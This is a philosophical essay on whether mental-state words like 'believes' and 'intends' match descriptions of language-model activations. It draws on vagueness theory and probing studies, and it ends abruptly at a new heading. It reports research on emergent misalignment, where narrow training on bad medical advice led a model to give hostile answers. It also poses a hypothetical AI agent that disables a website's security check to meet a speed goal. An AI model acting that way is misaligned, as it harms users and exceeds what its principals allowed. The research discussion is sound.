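# Whether "believes" and "intends" can be matched to descriptions of a neural network's activations

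## Mental-state words, activations and vagueness: the background

Users of language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) describe them with words they also use for people, such as "believes", "wants" and "intends". Engineers describe the same programs by the numbers that their parts take on while they run. Since the 1950s, philosophers of mind have argued about a similar pair of descriptions of people. They ask whether a statement about what someone believes corresponds to some statement about neurons and, if it does, whether the two statements concern one thing or two. The question is easier to pose for artificial networks, because anyone with access to a network can read every number in it, but it may not be easier to answer.

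A user asks a language model whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine. The model answers "Yes", and the user tells a friend, "It believes that the Danube is longer." This is a folk attribution, an everyday statement that something believes, wants or intends something. An engineer could describe the same moment differently. Halfway up the network, at the last position of the question, the activations were a list of several thousand numbers, such as 0.31, −1.20 and 0.07 (invented here, but much like real ones). Multiplying and adding these with other numbers in a certain way led to a high probability for the word "Yes". This is an activation-level description. It uses only the network's activations, its weights and mathematical relations among them, and doesn't mention rivers or beliefs.

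### How a transformer turns text into activations

A neural network consists of simple units in layers, with a numerical weight on each connection between units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight on that connection, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. For example, a unit might receive 2 and 1 over connections with weights 0.5 and −3, which gives a sum of 1 − 3 = −2. One common function replaces negative numbers with zero, so the activation would be 0. If the second weight were 1 instead, the same input would give an activation of 2.

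The transformer is the dominant design for language models. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) briefly explains how it works. The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding, which is at first the same wherever that token occurs. Successive layers revise these lists. In each layer, a mechanism called attention calculates how relevant the other positions in the text are to each position, and mixes information from them into the list there in proportion to their relevance. In a model that predicts text from left to right, only earlier positions count. In "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?", the list at "longer" can therefore reflect the mention of the Danube but not of the Rhine, so only lists at "Rhine" or later can reflect the whole comparison.

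Such a list of activations is called an activation vector, and there is one for each layer at each position. If the question is eight tokens long and the network has forty layers, there are 320 vectors, each perhaps thousands of numbers long. "The state of the network when it answered" could therefore mean one vector, the forty at one position, or all 320.

The network uses the topmost vector at the last position to compute P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), the probability of each token in its vocabulary given the tokens so far. Here "Yes" has a high probability. The program appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next token.

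The weights come from training. A procedure adjusts them little by little, over a vast body of text, so that the network predicts the next token better, and further training then shapes the model into something that can hold a conversation. After that the weights ordinarily stay as they are. Activations depend on the input: two people who put different questions to the same model at the same moment use the same weights and produce different activations. (The proportions in which attention mixes information also bear the name "weights", confusingly. The network computes them afresh for each text, so they belong with the activations.)

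### Occurrent and dispositional attitudes

Philosophers classify belief as a propositional attitude, a mental state directed at a proposition. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) also counts desire, intention and supposition as propositional attitudes. If someone intends to eat lunch soon, his intention is directed at the proposition that he eats lunch soon. Knowing which concepts are active in someone is not enough to know his attitude. The concepts "Danube", "Rhine" and "longer" can form a true proposition or a false one, and a system might believe the true one, merely suppose it for the sake of argument, or have it as a goal.

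Chalmers also uses an old distinction between occurrent attitudes, which are active at the moment, and dispositional ones, which are stored and can become active. His belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional because it persists while he is asleep. His judgment that France has won more medals than Australia is occurrent when he is actively making it. He proposes that in a neural network, occurrent attitudes would lie in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights.

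The proposal accounts for beliefs that persist while a model is idle. Most people willing to say that the river model believes the Danube is longer would still say so when nobody is using it, as they would of a sleeping geographer. The model has no activations then, but its weights remain. However, Chalmers makes the proposal only in passing, to explain the distinction, and leaves a lot open. The weights store all of the model's dispositions together, and the proposal doesn't identify the part that concerns the Danube. The activations also don't determine the model's answer by themselves. A vector leads to "Yes" only through the weights in the layers above it, and the same vector in a network with other weights might lead to "No" or to gibberish.

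The user's remark to her friend does not settle which kind of belief she meant, and she has probably never needed to decide. Chalmers grants that "belief" and "desire" are crude terms that share much of the vagueness of ordinary language. He expects theorists to refine them as they work toward his long-term aim, a running log of an AI system's attitudes.

### The linear probe

The simplest tool for getting from activations to something like a yes-or-no statement is the linear probe. It is a weighted sum of activations, fitted to labelled examples, whose value is compared with a cut-off:

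w·h + b

Here h is an activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length that belong to the probe, not the network, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Take a toy network with two activations, and let w = (1, 0), b = 0 and h = (3, 2). The value is 1 × 3 + 0 × 2 + 0 = 3. If the cut-off is 0, the probe outputs "yes". The second activation makes no difference because its weight is zero. For example, h = (3, −50) would also give 3, while h = (−1, 2) gives −1 and a "no".

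To fit a probe for true statements about rivers, a researcher would run several hundred true and false sentences through the network, record the activation vector for each at a chosen layer and position, and adjust w and b until most of the true sentences score above the cut-off and most of the false ones below it. The researcher would then test the probe on sentences not used in the fitting.

High accuracy on that test shows that one can recover the truth or falsity of such sentences from the activations, but not that the network uses this information. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with a grammatical example. A probe may tell from a vector whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, but the network might still choose its verbs in some other way. To find out, one has to remove the information about number, leave the rest intact as far as possible, and see whether the network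 makes errors in its verbs. In one experiment they describe, it did. In their view, this is still not enough, because a representation, unlike a mere cause, can be mistaken about what it represents. One therefore also needs a theory of what the pattern has the function of indicating.

Still, the probe gives an exactly defined predicate of network states, "has a value above 0 at this layer and position", which someone might offer as a match or a substitute for "believes". A predicate offered in this way is a counterpart predicate. What it would have to match depends on how close a relation to "believes" we want.

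### Type identity, token identity and supervenience

The words "type" and "token" come from counting words. A telegram that reads "love and love and love" contains two words if one counts types and five if one counts tokens. (The tokens into which a transformer cuts its text are a related idea, but "token identity" has nothing to do with them.)

Type identity, applied to the mind, is the claim that a mental property, such as believing that the Danube is longer than the Rhine, is a neural property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* includes lightning among its examples of identity. Every instance of lightning is an electric discharge. "Lightning" and "electric discharge" differ in meaning, and people recognised lightning long before they knew about electricity, but what they recognised was still an electric discharge. The fact that "believes" does not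 mean anything about activations is therefore no objection to type identity.

Token identity is the weaker claim that each particular mental event or state is a particular physical one, whether or not mental properties are physical properties. In an example the philosopher U. T. Place used in the 1950s, a particular table is an old packing case, though most tables are not packing cases. Similarly, the river model's believing something on this occasion might be a particular event in its network, while another model's believing the same thing might be a completely different kind of event.

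Gozzano and Hill point out in *New Perspectives on Type Identity* that type identity implies token identity. If being a pain is a neural property, then the pain in Jones's arm is an event in her brain, but one can accept that her pain is a brain event without accepting that being a pain is a neural property. They add that most defenders of type identity claim it only for states with a felt quality, such as pains and tastes, and deny it for beliefs, which is a reason for caution about a type identity between belief and activations. These defenders argue that a belief generally involves things outside the head. To believe that Cleopatra was of Macedonian descent, for example, is to stand in some relation to Cleopatra and to Macedonia. Place also would not extend the identity theory to beliefs, but because he thought of them as dispositions, comparable to the horsepower of a car. The Australian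 philosopher David Armstrong did identify beliefs with states of the brain.

Supervenience is the weakest of these relations. The mental supervenes on the physical if there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies a painting down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours as the original, because that arrangement cannot change unless the molecules do, so the colours supervene on the molecules. The painting's price and the fact that El Greco painted it do not. Whether a property supervenes therefore depends on which facts are included in the base, which here contains only the molecules. If beliefs depend in part on a system's surroundings or history, two networks with identical weights and activations could differ in belief, as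 the two canvases differ in price. The base would then have to include those surroundings or that history for belief to supervene on it.

Some properties supervene on each other, as the volume and surface area of perfect spheres do. The physical does not supervene on the mental, however, because things can be mentally alike but physically different. A washing machine and a paper bag, for example, are mentally alike because neither has a mind, but they have little in common physically. Any reduction of the mental to the physical requires the mental to supervene on the physical, but supervenience does not guarantee a reduction. Someone could be sure that every difference in belief comes with some difference in the network and still have no idea how to say what the beliefs are in terms of activations.

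### Borderline cases and the heap

Philosophers call a word vague if it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. A man 1.8 metres tall is a common example of a borderline case of "tall". Measuring his height more precisely will not settle whether he is tall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes vagueness from ambiguity, which a speaker can remove by saying which sense she meant. If the river user said she meant dispositional belief, she would remove an ambiguity in "believes", but borderline cases of dispositional belief would remain.

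Mahtani (2018) remarks in *Vagueness* that one has to look to logic and mathematics to find terms without borderline cases. Descriptions of activations also lack borderline cases, because a computer stores each activation to a fixed number of digits, so a probe's value is either above 0 or not. The contrast with vague mental-state words suggests an argument that a vague mental property could never be a precise neural one.

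Vague words also give rise to a paradox, the sorites, from the Greek word for a heap. Tradition credits it to Eubulides, in the fourth century BC. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) it runs:

- 1 grain of wheat does not make a heap.
- If 1 grain does not make a heap, then 2 grains do not.
- If 2 grains do not make a heap, then 3 grains do not.
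- And so on, up to: if 999,999 grains do not make a heap, then 1,000,000 grains do not.
- Therefore 1,000,000 grains do not make a heap.

The argument uses only one rule of inference, which it applies 999,999 times: from "A" and "if A then B", one may conclude "B". The first premise is plainly true, and each of the others seems true because one grain is too little to matter, but the conclusion is false.

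Any word will do for the argument if there is a series of cases along which neighbours barely differ, and the word clearly applies at one end and clearly fails to apply at the other. "Believes" seems to qualify. Suppose that there are 1,000 ways of putting the yes-or-no question about the Danube and the Rhine, and a series of models, otherwise alike, of which the first answers all 1,000 correctly, the next 999, and so on down to one that gets 500, as a tossed coin would. Grant that the first believes that the Danube is longer and the last has no belief in the matter. One wrong answer in a thousand can hardly turn a believer into a non-believer, and yet 500 such steps lead from one to the other. (Real belief surely depends on more than this one score, which is a simplification for the sake of the series.)

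Supervaluationists, among them Kit Fine, hold that a word is vague when speakers have left its meaning unsettled. "Believes" can be made exact in many ways, called precisifications. The admissible ones leave every clear case unchanged, and a sentence is true if it is true on all of them. Suppose any cut-off from 700 to 950 correct answers is admissible. Then it is true that a model with 980 believes, but neither true nor false that a model with 850 does. It is still true that the model with 850 either believes or does not, because that holds on every cut-off. The sorites fails because the general claim "one answer never makes a difference" is false on every precisification, although no single step in the series is false on all of them. An odd consequence is that it is true that some number is the lowest score at which a model believes, but not true of any particular number that it is the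 lowest. Critics also ask which precisifications are admissible. If a cut-off of 700 is admissible and 699 is not, there is still a sharp boundary, now between admissible and inadmissible cut-offs.

Epistemicists hold that "believes" has a sharp boundary, but that we cannot know where it lies. Perhaps the model with 812 correct answers believes and the one with 811 does not. One premise of the sorites is then false and classical logic is preserved, which is the view's main attraction. Timothy Williamson, its best-known defender, holds that the way speakers use a word fixes its boundary, through a connection too complicated for anyone to trace. He explains our ignorance by a margin for error. Someone who calls the model with 812 a believer would have said the same of the model with 811 and been wrong, so she is right by luck and does not know. Even supporters admit that this is hard to believe.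 Epistemicists must also ask us to accept a rule that we could not recognise, since we cannot recognise the boundary it fixes.

Degree theorists deny that a sentence must be wholly true or wholly false. Suppose "this model believes that the Danube is longer" has degree of truth 1 at 1,000 correct answers and 0 at 500, and falls by 0.002 with each answer lost. By a standard rule, due to the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, a conditional falls short of full truth by as much as its second part is less true than its first, so every step of the sorites has degree 0.998. Each premise is very nearly true, but the 500 small losses add up to the difference between full truth and full falsehood. This diagnosis is appealing, but degree theorists need to defend the choice of 0.002 and a straight line, and such choices are seldom defended. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* draws "tall"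 as an S-shaped curve, which results from letting the threshold vary around 180 centimetres with a standard deviation of 5; a man of 185 centimetres then gets about 0.84. But that figure is the probability that his height exceeds the threshold, and an epistemicist could accept it without believing in degrees of truth. Other critics object that the theory replaces one sharp line with infinitely many, between each degree and the next, and in Mark Sainsbury's words "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". Comparisons between cases are also a problem. Suppose one model answers 900 phrasings correctly but ignores the fact when it plans a river cruise, while another answers 800 correctly and plans the cruise accordingly. A degree theorist who ranks every case on a single scale has to say which of them it is truer to call a believer, and ordinary usage doesn't settle this.

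## Where the two vocabularies mismatch

The river models in the sorites series differed only in how many phrasings they answered correctly. Real believers differ in several respects, and someone can be a clear case of belief in one respect and a borderline case in another.

### Four ways in which "believes" is vague

The most familiar borderline cases of belief involve confidence. Someone who would bet her house that the Danube is longer than the Rhine believes it, while someone equally willing to bet either way does not. If someone is 70 per cent sure, speakers can reasonably disagree about whether she believes it, and English has no rule that sets an exact threshold.

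A belief also has to be reasonably stable. Suppose someone is sure that the answer to a question is the Danube whenever she looks at a map of Europe, and sure that it is the Rhine whenever she stands on a bridge in Cologne. She could switch to the Rhine once and still believe that the answer is the Danube, but not if she switched constantly. There is no exact number of switches at which she stops believing it.

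Beliefs also have effects, and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel bases his theory of belief on them. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000), he gives the example of someone who believes that there is beer in his fridge. This person will say so if asked, go to the fridge when he wants a beer, offer one to a thirsty guest, conclude that there is beer in the house, and feel surprised if he finds none. Schwitzgebel calls such a cluster of dispositions a dispositional stereotype. In his view, to believe something is just to match its stereotype to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, some are more central than others, and nobody could list them all.

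On Schwitzgebel's account, a person can deviate from the stereotype for a belief and still hold the belief. If Joe is too stingy to admit that he has beer, he still believes that he has it. Schwitzgebel calls such deviations excused, but he doubts that any rule separates them from unexcused ones, so there are borderline excuses as well as borderline beliefs. He was writing about human beings, and his stereotypes also include dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as the feeling of surprise. A system without experiences could match at most part of such a stereotype, and his account does not determine how much that would matter.

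Finally, it can be unclear what exactly someone believes. In another of Schwitzgebel's examples, a child reads that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 and remembers it, but she isn't sure whether Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. She may be fully confident and will give the same answer every time, but she will not conclude that Europeans landed there. A language model that always completes "The Danube is longer than the" with "Rhine", but cannot tell whether either is a river, would be in a similar position.

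Whether we say that the child believes it depends on why we ask. We might say so if we want to predict her mark in a quiz on dates, but not if we want to know what she understands about American history. Schwitzgebel thinks that her mental state is the same in both conversations and only the best way to describe it changes. This makes it hard to match "believes" to a single predicate of a network's state, because whether such a predicate applies does not depend on why we ask. We would need different predicates for different purposes.

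### In-between belief

Schwitzgebel's *In-Between Believing* (2001) introduced the term "in-between state of belief" for cases where it is not quite accurate to say either that someone believes something or that she fails to believe it. Schwitzgebel argued that such states are common.

Two examples from his longer account show what he had in mind. Ellen studied Spanish at school for four years and readily agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet when she talks about a male anarchist, she correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine. Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it over lunch with a friend, but when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she is suspicious and sees through his excuses. What does she believe while she is busy with a client's accounts and not thinking about him?

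Schwitzgebel argues that we could know everything about Geraldine's dispositions and still be unable to classify her as believing or not believing, because there is no further fact to know. She is quite sure of one thing in some situations and quite sure of the opposite in others, which is different from being 60 per cent confident, as she might be about an election.

Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, objects to each of the three cases of in-between belief in Schwitzgebel's 2001 paper. In his first year at university, Schwitzgebel knew the surname of Konstantin, who lived across the hall. He will have forgotten it at eighty, and in between he will remember it in some contexts and not in others. Rowbottom replies that even in that first year there were contexts in which Schwitzgebel would not have remembered it, for example if he had been blind drunk, so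 by this standard every belief would be in-between. Roshini, a teacher, lists the prime numbers correctly but gives a definition that includes the number 1. Rowbottom thinks she simply has inconsistent beliefs, as brilliant people sometimes do. Antonio feels certain in some situations that God exists and in others that he does not. Rowbottom points out that strength of feeling is a poor guide to strength of belief, since nobody feels strongly about what they take for granted.

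He is right that the cases differ in kind, and his reading of Roshini is at least as natural as Schwitzgebel's. For Antonio, he suggests that to be in-between is to have a degree of confidence that is highly sensitive to context. This is less damaging to Schwitzgebel's view than it looks, because the description already needs two quantities, how confident someone is and how easily the confidence shifts, and "highly sensitive" is itself vague. Ellen and Geraldine remain borderline cases on either view.

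People can also be in between believing and not believing something because their actions don't match their judgments. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, considers someone who sincerely declares that all races are intellectually equal but often acts and reacts as if they were not. She clearly makes the occurrent judgment that they are equal, but it is unclear whether she has the dispositional belief.

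### Goals, side effects and passing inclinations

"Intends" is vague in some of the same ways, and has two difficulties of its own. One is distinguishing what an agent aims at from what it merely brings about. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to make its website load faster, and the agent switches off a security check that was slowing the pages down. The agent surely didn't intend to make the site less secure if nothing in its processing registered that consequence, and surely did if it would have switched off the check even without any gain in speed. Most cases would lie between these. For example, the agent might have noted the risk and gone ahead, but would have kept the check if another method had been equally fast. Many people would then call the loss of security a side effect, though others would say that switching off a security check and making a site less secure are so nearly the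 same thing that no one could intend only one of them.

The other line is between a plan and a passing inclination. A man who thinks on Monday that it would be nice to see Vienna doesn't yet intend to go. By the time he has bought a ticket and declined an invitation for that weekend, he does, but there is no exact point at which the intention began. Similarly, an AI agent might write "could email the supplier" in its working notes and drop the idea two lines later, or it might keep the idea for forty steps and arrange the other steps around it. If it keeps the idea for three steps and gives up at the first obstacle, that is a borderline case of "intends".

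These two distinctions are independent. The man in Vienna may have planned for weeks to take a taxi that he knew would pollute the air, though pollution was never his goal. Someone who slams a door in anger may have the noise as his goal without having planned it.

### Models that speak as Darwin

Researchers can create borderline cases of belief by training or instructing a language model to play someone with outdated opinions. A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 will assert that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) asked whether such a role changes only what the model says, or also what it represents as true. They mainly used Meta's Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, and repeated the main experiments on a smaller model, Qwen 3.

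Four methods were used to give the model a role. The lightest was a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation that describes the character. The second placed up to 32 questions and answers before the conversation, covering the character's life without naming him. Neither method changes the weights. The third, persona fine-tuning, adjusted the weights by training the model on 300 answers written in character. The most thorough, Open Character Training, started with a short written description of the character's voice and worldview. It trained the model to prefer answers that fit this description over its own out-of-character ones, and then trained it on self-descriptions in that voice.

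One comparison case was emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, here bad medical advice, makes it behave badly in unrelated matters. A Llama model trained this way gave harmful or hostile answers to open-ended questions 6 per cent of the time.

Ten of the 15 characters were historical people, and five were typical figures of an era, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each one, the researchers collected 240 false statements, 120 the character would have believed and 120 on similar topics the character would have rejected. A linear probe, fitted to 800 true and 800 false statements of other kinds, then scored each statement on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Since all 240 statements are false, a difference in scores between the two sets cannot come from their truth.

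They also tested behaviour. In one test they put the false claim into the model's own earlier turn and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other they asked a further question whose answer depends on the claim. A second language model judged whether the first stood by the claim, or reasoned from it. For Llama the results were:

| Training | Rise in probe score of false claims | Stands by the claim | Reasons from the claim |
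|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After persona fine-tuning, the model answered in character 98 per cent of the time when asked who it was. But the character's false beliefs had a probe score of only 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true statements that people of the time accepted. With a system prompt alone, the model always gave its identity in character. Scores fell for both true and false statements, but they fell less for the character's false beliefs. The role therefore affected the activations, but it did not make the character's false beliefs score like true statements.

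The figures in the table measure different things, so they don't form a single spectrum from changed speech to changed representation. The +0.12 for character training is the rise beyond any rise in the matched false statements, measured at layer 30. The +0.28 was measured at layer 56 and covers only denials of historical atrocities and praise for those who committed them. The 56 and 82 per cent for emergent misalignment cover 390 false statements of all sorts, including plain errors of fact. The probe score for those errors rose by only 0.01, yet the model often stood by them too. In an appendix, Sturgeon and colleagues attribute this persistence to a general rigidity.

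Rigidity is an odd sign of belief because, according to Helton's *The Revisability View of Belief*, philosophers widely hold that a mental state must respond to evidence to be a belief. "Many experts disagree" is weak evidence, and a person who abandoned a claim on first hearing it was probably not convinced of the claim. But it would also be doubtful that a system believed a claim if no evidence could make it give the claim up, so a higher score on this test does not always indicate stronger belief.

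The probe scores correlate weakly with the model's behaviour (about 0.21). After persona fine-tuning, the model stood by about 7 per cent of the claims whose probe score was one standard deviation below average, and 27 per cent of those one standard deviation above. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for the probe scores and the two behavioural tests taken together, and do not claim that the model literally believes anything. This usage is sensible, but it leaves open what to say when the three measures disagree.

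A model can also be unstable within a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a probe to yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They gave the network each question with both answers and computed

φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)

where φ is the probe's score, q the question, a⁺ the right answer and a⁻ the wrong one. A positive difference means that the right answer scores higher. Summed over many questions, the differences give a margin.

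The researchers first told Gemma 3, a model from Google, that it was "opposite day" and it should give wrong answers. After a few turns the margin was negative. The probe might only have picked up which answer the model was supposed to give, so they fitted a new one that also had to work on opposite day. Then they replayed a conversation scripted elsewhere, not generated by Gemma, in which an AI explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The margin stayed positive for general knowledge but turned negative for questions on the topic of the conversation. A science-fiction story, clearly presented as one, had much less effect.

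This seems to conflict with Sturgeon and colleagues, who found that prompting hardly moved their probe towards the character's beliefs. But the two studies used different models, topics and probes. Sturgeon and colleagues read the activations at the end of a user's statement, while the other study read them at a "Yes" or "No" in the model's own answer. Perhaps both are right, and a role changes what the network registers about its own answers more than what it registers about other people's statements. Either way, two reasonable counterpart predicates for "believes" can give different impressions of the same sort of pretence.

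### Vague words for brains and networks

Scientific terms can be vague, just as everyday words can. Haueis (2013), in *Vagueness and Mechanistic Explanation in Neuroscience*, finds plenty of vagueness in the vocabulary of brain science. Anatomists divide the cortex, the brain's outer layer, into areas partly by the kinds of cells there. One area has unusually large neurons, known as Betz cells. These cells become sparser towards the neighbouring area, and some occur outside their own area. For some patches of tissue near the edge, there is no fact about which area they belong to. A better microscope or a larger sample of brains wouldn't help, because the transition is gradual within each brain.

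Haueis makes a similar claim about "neural activity" in brain scans. Researchers count a small region as active if the p-value for a change in its blood oxygen is below some threshold, often 0.05, though 0.051 or 0.052 would be just as reasonable. This example is weaker, because a p-value measures the strength of the evidence and tends to fall as researchers collect more data, even if the region responds exactly as before. His argument about mechanisms is better. Every neuron has at least a weak causal connection to every other. If one neuron makes too little difference to belong to the mechanism behind some ability, then a neuron that makes barely more difference doesn't belong either, and so on until no neurons are left in the mechanism.

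He also distinguishes gradual vagueness from combinatory vagueness, which arises when a word is associated with a list of features but doesn't require any particular combination of them. For example, Catholicism is clearly a religion and communism is a doubtful case, but not because communism falls slightly short in a single quantity. On Schwitzgebel's account, "believes" is vague in both ways.

Every activation in an artificial network is an exact number, but someone still has to choose what to calculate from those numbers. After Open Character Training, Sturgeon and colleagues measured the rise of the character's false beliefs at layer 56 of Llama in three ways. The rise was +0.20 with a probe fitted afresh to the trained model, +0.04 with the original probe and scale, and +0.39 with the original probe and a new scale. The researchers think the low figure mostly reflects a scale that no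 longer suited the trained model. In all three measurements the claims moved towards the truths, but the largest rise is almost ten times the smallest.

Researchers lose precision when they sort and name what they have calculated, and more exact calculation can't restore it. By a "feature" they usually mean a direction in the space of activation vectors that is associated with some property, such as truth. They compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions coincide and close to 0 for two directions picked at random. Sturgeon and colleagues compared Llama's truth direction before and after different kinds of training. The cosine was about 0.82 after persona fine-tuning, 0.58 after emergent misalignment and 0.40 after character training. Calculating these cosines to more decimal places would not help settle whether the trained model has the same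 truth feature, now pointing another way, or a new one.

Circuits have the same vagueness as Haueis's mechanisms. A circuit is the set of parts of a network that together perform some task. Suppose an engineer disables the parts of the river model one at a time and records how far the probability of "Yes" falls. A few parts might lower it by 0.3, some dozens by 0.01 and thousands by less than 0.0001. Unless she chooses a cutoff, the circuit will be the whole network. Some parts might also matter for one phrasing of the question but not for another, which would add combinatory vagueness to the gradual vagueness of the cutoff.

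"Represents" is a worse match, because using it requires judging how well the direction sorts true from false, over which inputs, and whether the network uses the direction at all. The direction that Lampinen and colleagues found keeps sorting general knowledge correctly while it sorts claims about chakras backwards. The same measurements are consistent with saying that it represents truth and the network has made a mistake about chakras, or that it represents something else, such as what fits the present conversation.

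An engineer can define two directions as the same feature if their cosine similarity is at least 0.5. This makes her use of "feature" exact, but only because she chose a threshold, and a colleague who chose 0.6 would describe the same network just as accurately.

### Three kinds of mismatch

The simplest mismatch is that "believes" is vague and a probe score is exact. Suppose someone matches "believes" to "has a probe score above 0.5". A model that scores 0.49 on the aether claim then does not believe it and one that scores 0.51 does, although no English speaker would draw a line between them. One could leave a gap by treating scores from 0.4 to 0.6 as undecided. Haueis describes a brain-mapping method that similarly uses two thresholds with a class of undecided points between them, and notes that, like supervaluationism, it faces the same problem again at the edges of the gap.

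Another mismatch arises because "believes" and "has a truth feature that marks this claim as true" are both vague, but about different cases. Two vague terms can match well if their unclear cases are roughly the same, as with "bald" and "short of hair on the head". After emergent misalignment, Llama often stood by plain factual errors on which the probe had hardly moved. The feature fairly clearly did not mark those claims as true, but the behaviour made the model at least a borderline believer. Conversely, if training has turned the truth direction a long way, it may be unsettled whether the model still has the same feature, even though it says that Paris is the capital of France, stands by that answer and plans train journeys accordingly. Making one term more exact would not remove the mismatch, because the other term's unclear cases would remain.

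The last mismatch is that belief has many dimensions, while a probe's value is a single number. A researcher who ranks believers by that number has the same problem as the degree theorist, who must rank models that do well in different respects. In the table, the model with character training stands by its false claims slightly more often than the misaligned one, 62 per cent against 56, but reasons from them less often, 70 per cent against 82. (The two models faced different claims, so the exact gap doesn't mean much.) Geraldine's case raises the same problem for people. She and a man who is truly undecided about his own son might both get 0.5 on a scale of belief, but she will search her son's room tonight and defend him at lunch tomorrow, and he will do neither.

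A researcher could instead record many numbers, such as a probe score in each of twenty contexts and measures of how much the network uses the information when it answers, reasons and plans. This record would distinguish Geraldine from the man who is unsure. But to reduce it to "believes" or "does not believe", the researcher would have to decide how much weight to give each number. The teacher who marks the quiz on dates would choose different weights from the teacher who wants to know whether the child understands who the Pilgrims were.

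## Whether a vague mental property can be identical with a precise neural one

A defender of type identity could accept all of these mismatches and reply that they are only between words. Lightning was an electric discharge long before anyone could describe it that way. Similarly, believing that the Danube is longer than the Rhine might be the property of having a probe score above 0.5, or some more complicated property of activations, even if the two descriptions fit each other badly. But there is an argument from vagueness against every identity of this kind, and improving the probe would not answer it.

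### The argument from vagueness

The argument runs:

- The property of believing that the Danube is longer than the Rhine has borderline cases.
- The property of having a probe score above 0.5 has no borderline cases.
- If two properties are identical, then either both have borderline cases or neither does.
- Therefore, believing that the Danube is longer is not the property of having a probe score above 0.5.

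The claim about identical properties is an instance of Leibniz's law (if a is b, then whatever is true of a is true of b). The reasoning is valid, even if a researcher replaces the single score with twenty probe scores and an exact rule for combining them.

The argument also applies to non-mental properties. Baldness has borderline cases and having fewer than 10,000 hairs does not, so baldness is not identical with that property or any other exact property of a man's scalp. Hardly anyone infers that bald men have something extra besides the state of their scalps. So even if the argument is sound, it may show less about belief than it seems to.

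### The dispute over pain

This argument is modeled on a dispute about pain between the philosophers David Papineau, José Luis Bermúdez and Christopher Mole, and extends it to belief.

In *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, Papineau defends a view he developed in his book *Thinking About Consciousness* (2002). He holds that pain is a material property, meaning a physical property or one that supervenes on physical properties. He argues that physics rules out physical effects from anything independent of the physical world, so if pain were independent of it, pain could never make anyone wince. He also holds that our concept of pain is vague.

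His case for vagueness begins by supposing that scientists find a physical property, P, that people have whenever they report pain and lack whenever they deny it. There will then also be a structural property, S, the causal organisation that P produces, described without mentioning what it is made of. P and S always occur together in human beings, but an imaginary "silicon doppelganger", with the same organisation as a human being but a different chemistry, has S without P. If pain is S, the doppelganger feels pain when someone pricks it with a pin, and if pain is P, it doesn't. Asking it can't settle the question, because its organisation guarantees that it will say the words "I am in pain" either way.

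Papineau thinks science can't discover whether the doppelganger is in pain because there is no fact to discover. Nobody's use of "pain" has ever settled whether the word stands for P or S. He compares this to an example of Ned Block's, in which an Arctic people has a word for whale oil and then acquires a petroleum product that looks and works the same. Their word applies to the new product if it stands for anything with that look and use, but not if it stands for a substance with a certain chemistry or origin. Nothing in their earlier usage had decided between these meanings.

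As Papineau points out, this vagueness is about what kind of property the word stands for, whereas the vagueness of "bald" is about where to draw a line along a scale. "Believes" is probably vague in both ways. Speakers have never settled how confident a believer must be, or whether believing is a matter of internal states, organisation or dispositions to behave.

Many people feel there must be a further fact about whether the doppelganger is really in pain. Papineau attributes this feeling to an illusion created by the special way we think about our own experiences. *Thinking about Consciousness*, a review of his book in the London Review of Books, objects that the feeling doesn't go away when someone points out the supposed mistake. Belief should be easier in this respect, because philosophers commonly take it to be a concept that we define by typical causes and effects. Papineau contrasts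 such concepts with concepts of experience, and says that whether one of them covers a creature like the doppelganger looks like something we can simply decide.

Papineau's argument that "pain" is vague is disputed, and *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006) concludes that it fails. But "believes" can be shown to be vague without that argument, using an ordinary case rather than imaginary creatures. Geraldine is sure over lunch that her son doesn't smoke marijuana but suspicious when he comes home, so she is a borderline case of believing that he doesn't.

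Bermúdez (2004), in *Vagueness, phenomenal concepts and mind-brain identity*, attributes four claims to Papineau: felt properties such as pain exist, each is identical to some material property, our concepts of them refer to those material properties, and these concepts are vague. He argues that the four cannot all be true. Mole, in *Supervaluation for Papineau's Phenomenal Concepts*, explains the conflict as follows. If pain is a material property, then "is in pain" refers to a material property, and it seems definitely true of that property that the phrase refers to it. But Papineau says of every material property that it is at most vaguely true that "is in pain" refers to it.

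Bermúdez's objection is about what a word refers to, while the argument from vagueness is about properties themselves. But both depend on the assumption that if a vague word stands for a property, there must be some particular property that it clearly stands for.

### Jones's beer

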